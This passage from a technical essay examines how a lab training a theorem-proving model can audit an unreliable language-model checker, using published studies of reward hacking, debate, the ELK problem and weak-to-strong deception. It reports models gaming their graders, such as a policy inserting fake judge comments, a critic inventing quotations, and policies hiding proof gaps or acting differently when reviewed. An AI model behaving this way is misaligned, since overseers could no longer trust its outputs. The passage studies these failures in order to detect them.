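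They then have to weight the results. If they find 12 flawed proofs among the 400 and one among the 200, each of the 12 represents ten proofs and the one from the 200 represents 30. The estimate is therefore 150 flawed proofs in 10,000, or 1.5%. Without weighting, it would be 13 in 600, or 2.2%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests audits that also divide answers by stated confidence before sampling, but it uses them to estimate accuracy on benchmark questions, not during training.

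#### The auditor's own mistakes

An auditor that shares the checker's blind spots will accept the same wrong answers, so a second language model is a poor choice unless people have measured its accuracy on the checker's confident errors. An auditor can also flag correct answers, and these false alarms make up a larger share of its reports as real errors become rarer. If 10 of 1,000 audited proofs are flawed, an auditor that catches eight of them but wrongly flags 3% of the sound proofs will report about 38 errors, about 30 of them false.

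*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* shows how much an audit's result can change as its rules are revised. The paper examined all 2,821 programs in one set that had earned reward but failed a stricter test suite. Some of these programs were correct, and the stricter tests were at fault. The paper used written rules to separate these programs from the truly wrong ones, and a person approved each version of the rules. Over several revisions, the share classed as truly wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. The paper also found that agreement between training runs was weak evidence that a test was broken, because five runs could share the same wrong convention. The theorem laboratory should therefore have a second mathematician read every flagged proof, and some of the unflagged ones, before it counts the errors.

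#### Repeating the audit

The audit has to continue during training because the policy keeps changing. But if the laboratory audits ten checkpoints and each result has a 5% chance of being falsely reassuring, the chance that at least one is could be as high as 40% if the audits are independent. One solution is to allow only a 0.5% chance at each checkpoint. The upper bound on the error rate, when a sample of n answers contains no errors, then rises from about 3/n to 5.3/n, so certifying a 1% error rate takes about 530 error-free answers at each checkpoint instead of 300.

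More efficient methods exist for data that arrive one item at a time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a range for the average human label that stays valid however often someone looks at it, so the audit can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. The guarantee requires random selection with known probabilities, but it doesn't require the language-model judges to be accurate. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the range to 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. It assumes that all the answers come from one fixed distribution, so the laboratory could use it within a checkpoint but would have to start again when the policy changes.

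#### Deciding when to stop

The laboratory should decide before training which audit result will stop the run, because bad results are tempting to explain away when a rising acceptance rate looks like progress. The rule should track errors the checker accepts as a share of all answers, as well as of accepted ones. If the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 proofs and nine of those are flawed, 3% of the accepted proofs are bad. If it later accepts 800 of 1,000 and 16 of those are flawed, that figure falls to 2%, but accepted flawed proofs have risen from 0.9% to 1.6% of all proofs.

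A reasonable rule is to stop training if the upper bound on this share exceeds a set limit, or if the same flaw turns up in proofs of several different theorems. A repeated flaw suggests that the policy can learn to exploit it, even while the overall share is low. The laboratory should then return to a checkpoint from before the flaw spread. Blocking only that flaw is not enough, because the policies that Lyu and colleagues studied soon found another.

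### When nobody can judge the answers

Audits need someone who can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. For the longest proofs, even the mathematicians may be unreliable.

A partial solution is to test the grader on answers that have deliberately been made wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) changes the meaning of a known correct answer, then tests whether the grader still accepts it. Any acceptance is certain to be a false positive, so nobody has to judge the answer. One automatic mathematics grader rejected off-by-one answers below 10,000 but accepted all of them from 10,000 upward, because it allowed errors in proportion to the size of the number. The theorem laboratory could similarly break a step in a known long proof. This would reveal only the kinds of error that the laboratory thinks to plant, and the policy may find others.

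The laboratory could also try to improve the checker through debate, in which a second model criticizes each answer before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller, fixed Gemini model as the judge. The model being trained played both roles, writing a solution as "Alice" and a short critique as "Bob". The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results.

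Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and she began to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained these comments. With Bob, the judge's agreement with the true answers stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
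|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy was small, though it closed about 45% of the gap to training on true answers. The lasting accuracy matters more to a laboratory without an answer key, which can't tell when to stop training. But slower training may account for some of the apparent stability. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep debate stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

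When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, it lost accuracy even with Bob's critique. Letting Alice reply to the critique largely made up for the loss. The arguments were often poor. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

Bob can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew long and he won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw this in a similar experiment, where accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with false objections.

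Debate can help only if the critic contributes knowledge that the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that on programming and logic tasks, debate improved verdicts only when the critic was better at recognizing correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and further rebuttals made little difference. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the best of several answers instead of training a model. They found that more rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but that optimizing the critic as well as the policy added almost nothing.

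Debate might widen the theorem laboratory's reliable region. If the checker's error rate stays below 5% only on half-page proofs when it works alone, but on proofs of up to four pages when it has a critic, the laboratory can give reward on more theorems. It would have to confirm these error rates by auditing accepted proofs of each length, and repeat the audits as the critic changes, because the critic is now part of the grader.

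Audits of shorter proofs may also give some warning about longer ones. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in reward from the judge carried over to new problems better than gains from an answer key. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors vary less between problems than mathematical skills do. If so, the mathematicians could catch some of the policy's tricks in proofs short enough to read. They would still miss any trick that works only in long proofs, such as hiding a gap among hundreds of routine steps.

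## Checking how the model behaves where it got no reward

A policy trained only on short proofs will eventually have to write long ones. No long proof earned reward, so training never directly reinforced a flawed one. But training still changes how the policy writes long proofs, because the same weights produce short and long proofs.

For one small update, the size of this effect is easy to write down. Suppose the update reinforces answer y to problem x, with advantage A and learning rate η. The log-probability of another answer y′, to a problem x′ that the laboratory never grades, then changes by about

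η × A × ∇log π(y′|x′) · ∇log π(y|x).

The product at the end is large when the same changes to the weights make both answers more likely. Withholding reward on long proofs removes the updates from grading long proofs, but updates from grading short proofs can still change how the model writes long ones. Suppose a certain trick appears in 1% of long proofs, and 500 updates on short proofs each add 0.004 to its log-odds there. Its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its frequency rises to nearly 7%.

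Good habits spread in the same way. A policy that learns to check every case in a short proof may also check them in a long one, which would help explain why training on easy data can raise accuracy on hard problems. Spillover can also be surprisingly broad. In Yue and Vance's experiment, verdicts on twelve questions about former capitals changed the model's answers to many other questions of the same kind.

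### Two policies that earn the same reward

One policy might write the best proof it can and leave any gap visible, while another writes whatever the checker is most likely to accept. If the checker makes no mistakes on half-page theorems, it accepts exactly the correct proofs, so both policies earn the same reward there. On a ten-page theorem that neither can prove, the first policy leaves the gap visible and the second hides it.

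Grading more short proofs can't separate the two policies if the checker is perfect on them. If it is only nearly perfect, the reward favours the second policy. Suppose each policy can prove 980 of 1,000 short theorems. The checker wrongly rejects 3% of correct proofs because of their style, and it wrongly accepts 5% of well-disguised flawed ones. The first policy earns reward on about 951 theorems. The second avoids the style that leads to wrong rejections and disguises its 20 failures, so it earns reward on about 981. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the wrong rejections, so the laboratory should keep them rare, as well as the wrong acceptances.

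*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the same problem using an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by choosing among complicated plans. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show under a given plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

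A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can give reliable answers only for simple scenes, so the reporter is trained on those alone. Two very different reporters would fit the training data perfectly:

- **The direct translator** finds where the predictor's calculations represent the diamond and reports its location.
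- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree wherever people judge correctly. If a thief tampers with the camera in a way nobody could detect, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. When the training labels are all correct, both have the same training loss, so the loss doesn't favor either. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better.

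One remedy is to add training cases where the truth is known but an observer would get it wrong. In the vault, a person could plan a trick and then label the scene, knowing what really happened. The theorem laboratory's mathematicians could plant flaws that the checker misses and train the policy to avoid them. Christiano and colleagues object that this rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a more careful observer. The laboratory would still benefit, because a policy that imitates a careful mathematician fails on fewer theorems than one that imitates the checker.

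### Which policy training is likely to produce

There are two reasons to expect training to produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator. The direct translator needs only a way to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason. The direct translator may also need less computation, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is.

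Similar reasons apply to theorem proving. A pretrained language model has learned from many correct proofs and may already represent whether a step follows from the previous ones. If so, training on short proofs would only have to get the model to use this ability, which is how Hase and colleagues explain the benefit of easy examples. To imitate the checker, the model would have to learn the checker's blind spots, and short proofs reveal little about them because the checker rarely misjudges short proofs.

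But these advantages are not certain. If the predictor represents the world as individual atoms, finding the diamond in its calculations could be more complicated than simulating a person, so a training penalty on complexity would favour the human simulator. The saving in computation could also disappear if human judgement is easy to reproduce on the training scenes.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could exploit this by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

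In the theorem laboratory, the checker may be especially easy to imitate because it is also a language model. The policy and the checker probably learned from much of the same text, so they will often miss the same flaws in a proof. The policy might then write proofs that the checker accepts without having to learn much about the checker.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that training on easy cases doesn't guarantee the right behaviour, but not how often the wrong behaviour would result.

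### An early experiment with conflicting goals

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for misbehaviour in cases that a weak supervisor can't judge. They trained a weak model on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which humans had marked the less harmful answer. They then had the weak model label another 4,000 pairs and trained a stronger model on those labels. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B.

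Yang and colleagues also trained the strong model on human labels. They counted a test pair as known to a model if the version of that model trained on human labels gave the correct choice at least 75% confidence. The important pairs were those known to the strong model but not to the weak one.

They then added a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In the "explicit" version, an extra training term pushed the strong model further toward the harmful answer whenever it already leaned that way. In the "implicit" version, the strong model also trained on up to 4,000 pairs that rewarded helpfulness.

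Their "deception score" is the share of the strong model's new mistakes that fall on test pairs known only to the strong model. A mistake is new if the model got the pair right without the conflict and wrong with it. If the conflict causes 200 new mistakes and 80 of them are on pairs known only to the strong model, the score is 0.4.

When the models were reward models, every score was around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5. The score rose as the gap in ability between the two models grew. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained policies with DPO and a related method, SimPO. In those experiments, the strong model received only the weak model's choices, not its confidence.

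A high score doesn't by itself show that the strong model makes more of its mistakes where the weak model lacks knowledge. If only the strong model knows 40% of the test pairs, evenly spread mistakes would also give a score of 0.4. Yang and colleagues addressed this by showing that, with the largest GPT-2 as the weak model, the score grew faster than the share of such pairs. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

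A simpler explanation is that the strong model learned these cases less firmly. The weak model's labels are often wrong on pairs it doesn't know, so the strong model may get them right only narrowly, and a small push in another direction is enough to change its choice. The one example that Yang and colleagues describe in detail fits this explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the models gave the harmless answer these probabilities:

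| Model | Probability of the harmless answer |
|---|---|
| Weak model, human labels | 43% |
| Strong model, human labels | 99% |
| Strong model, weak labels only | 53% |
| Strong model, weak labels and helpfulness data | 30% |

The strong model trained on weak labels was barely right before the conflicting goal was added.

In the experiment most relevant to withholding reward, Yang and colleagues discarded every weak label that was wrong or had less than 75% confidence, and reduced the helpfulness data to match. This filter was better than a real confidence gate because it used the true labels to remove confident errors. Even so, it did not reliably lower the deception score.

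One possible reason is that the filter removed supervision from the difficult pairs while the helpfulness training continued to affect them. The theorem laboratory could create the same problem if it withheld the checker's reward on long proofs but still gave a bonus for a clear, confident style, because nothing would counteract the bonus on those proofs. But the score is only a share of the new mistakes, so it could stay the same even if the filter greatly reduced their number.

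The conflict between goals was artificial, and its explicit version directly rewarded harmful choices. The experiment therefore shows where mistakes appear when a model is under pressure to make them, but it doesn't show that training on weak labels creates that pressure. Yang and colleagues also found mistakes in the same area without a conflicting goal, but acknowledge that wrong labels could have caused them. They ran each experiment once and did not use online reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains on answers it has just written.

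#### Later evidence

Later work has discussed this concern but not resolved it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which lets a strong model decide when it needs a weak label, cites the earlier finding as a reason its selection method might not be fully robust.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem without adding a conflicting goal. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters supplied labels for one with 8 billion. The researchers trained each model either by imitating preferred answers or by reinforcement learning. They then measured the share of the strong model's mistakes that it made confidently on pairs where the weak model was unsure.

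| Dataset and training of the weak model | Strong model trained by imitation | Strong model trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, imitation | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF, imitation | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF, reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Reinforcement learning gave the higher figure in all four comparisons, but the evidence is weak because the strong models performed at about chance, choosing the wrong answer on 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs. A model that guesses will make more confident mistakes whenever its confidence varies more, regardless of what it has learned about its supervisor.

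The 45.7% figure is also hard to reconcile with the standard deviation of that model's confidence across the test set, which Osooli and colleagues report as only 0.117. That is too small for so many confident mistakes, so at least one of the two numbers is probably wrong. The researchers describe their results, which cover only eight setups, as exploratory.

### What training on easy cases picks out

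The argument for the intended behaviour depends on correctness being the most prominent feature that easy examples share. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, under less favourable conditions than most earlier work. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and tried to extract judgements about whether a claim was true.

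Their main tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They made two copies of a prompt containing a claim, one ending in a positive answer such as "True" and the other in a negative one such as "False". They took the activations at the last token of each copy and subtracted the average for that ending, to remove the effect of the word itself. The claim's truth score is the difference between the numbers the probe assigns to the two copies.

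The easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Canavan and colleagues then applied it, without further training, to mathematics solutions, political statements, online comments and computer commands. The probe is therefore a grader trained on easy examples, not a policy trained on them.

They compared it with methods that use no labels:

- Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two copies confident and opposite scores.
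- Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the direction along which the difference between the copies varies most.
- Bootstrapped prompting asks the model to label some examples, puts those labels in the next prompt, and repeats the process.

They also tried two ways to improve the probes. One combined the training objectives of the easy-to-hard probe and contrast-consistent search. The other combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by how well it agreed with the others or by how well it performed on the easy statements.

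#### Misleading features

The first test used grade-school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor gives the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2 points.

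When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On online comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting tended to detect toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the question was about sexual explicitness.

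The easy-to-hard probe failed in both cases, although its training data had nothing to do with politics or toxicity. So accurate labels on easy examples did not ensure that the probe would respond to the right feature elsewhere. A grader trained this way on short proofs might respond to an appeal to authority in a long proof instead of to the argument.

#### Unbalanced training data

Some methods learn from unlabelled examples of the hard task, but in practice nearly all of these examples may be of one kind. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences were honest attempts at a task, and others downloaded and ran dummy malware. The training sets contained 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences.

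When at least 99% of the commands were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. The balance of the commands could not affect that probe, because it had learned only from statements about numbers. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, the best evidence in the study that judgement can carry over from easy cases. On the 8-billion-parameter model it was only 0.67, while contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 when its training data was balanced.

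The safe and malicious commands also differed in their source. A weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. This difference is unrelated to malice but may have affected the scores, though it is unclear whether it made the task easier or harder.

Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On the math problems, contrast-consistent search and PCA did as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, but significantly worse when all were right.

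#### Questions without an answer

A good method should give middling scores to claims that have no definite truth value. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. They measured

relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(mixture),

where Var is the variance of the truth scores and the mixture draws equally from the two kinds of claim. If both kinds have the same distribution of scores, the result is 50%. If their averages are equal but the mathematics scores have four times the variance, it is 80%.

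Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics solutions, but every method without labels for the hard task, including the easy-to-hard probe, had a relative confidence below 60%. Their predictions were nearly as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics. A probe trained on labelled examples of both kinds did well, so the model's activations contained the necessary information.

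No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues tested only probes and prompts, without fine-tuning the models or using reinforcement learning. Their results show that easy labels can pick out the wrong feature in a fixed model, but not whether a policy trained on easy problems would learn to pursue the wrong goal.

### A four-way comparison

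Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures can go unnoticed when nobody has the true answers. To test its policy, the theorem laboratory therefore needs problems that are hard for the checker but whose solutions the laboratory can verify another way. The policy could write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. The language-model checker would judge them without running that program, and the laboratory would run it separately to find out which proofs are correct.

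The laboratory trains copies of the same starting policy in three ways and keeps one copy untrained:

1. **No training.** This measures how the policy behaves at the start.
2. **Weak reward everywhere.** The checker's verdicts determine the reward on easy and hard theorems.
3. **Reward in the reliable region only.** The checker's verdicts determine the reward on easy theorems, and hard ones have no effect on training.
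4. **True reward everywhere.** Lean's verdicts determine the reward on all theorems.

The laboratory should give all training runs the same number of updates and repeat each run several times. Except in the fourth condition, Lean's verdicts must not influence training, including the choice of when to stop.

Each policy then attempts 1,000 new hard theorems. Lean determines which proofs are correct, and the laboratory records which wrong proofs the checker accepts. The invented results below include two possible outcomes for the third condition.

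| Training | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and not accepted | Share of wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 170 | 680 | 20% |
| Weak reward everywhere | 160 | 588 | 252 | 70% |
| Reliable region only, outcome A | 210 | 237 | 553 | 30% |
| Reliable region only, outcome B | 210 | 395 | 395 | 50% |
| True reward everywhere | 300 | 245 | 455 | 35% |

The number of correct proofs shows how much skill carried over. Training with reward only in the reliable region added 60 correct proofs and training with true reward added 150, so the restricted reward recovered 40% of the possible gain. Training with weak reward everywhere recovered only 7%. These percentages use the recovered-gap measure from weak-to-strong generalization, with the untrained policy as the baseline.

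Outcomes A and B have the same accuracy, so they differ only in their wrong proofs. In both, the checker accepts a larger share of wrong proofs than it did before training. This alone doesn't prove that the policy has learned to exploit the checker, because better policies tend to make more convincing mistakes. In the fourth condition, the checker accepts 35% of the policy's wrong proofs even though the policy never trained on the checker's verdicts, which shows how large that effect can be.

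The 30% in outcome A is below that level, so it is not evidence that exploitation carried over from easy theorems. The 50% in outcome B is well above it, although the policy is less skilled than the one trained with true reward. There, withholding reward still worked better than weak reward everywhere, but it did not prevent exploitation on the hard theorems.

If the third condition instead gave 150 correct proofs and 170 accepted wrong ones, training in the reliable region would have had no measurable effect on hard theorems. The laboratory would then need to extend the region or find a better grader to make progress on them.

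An extra training run on the same easy theorems, with Lean's verdicts as the reward, would help explain outcome B. If the checker then accepted only 30% of the wrong proofs on hard theorems, its mistakes on easy ones would be the likely cause of the 50% rate in outcome B. If it still accepted 50%, the more likely cause would be training only on easy theorems, for example because short proofs taught the policy to skip steps.

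The laboratory can also look more directly for the difference between the two imagined policies. Lean lets an author mark a step as unproved. Suppose the starting policy does this in 40% of its failed proofs, and the share falls to 5% after training in the reliable region but only to 35% after training with true reward on the same theorems. The policy trained in the reliable region has then become more likely to hide gaps in its proofs, even if the checker still catches most of them.

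Part of the test should run without any sign that someone will grade the answers. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that depends on signs of review, at least in a model that already has traits that favour such behaviour.

Finally, the laboratory should break down the results by proof length, since the theorems it most wants to prove may need longer proofs than any in the test. Suppose the checker accepts 25% of wrong two-page proofs, 35% of wrong four-page proofs and 55% of wrong eight-page proofs from the policy trained in the reliable region, but near 35% at every length from the policy trained with true reward. That trend would be a strong reason not to trust the checker's approval of twenty-page proofs from the first policy.
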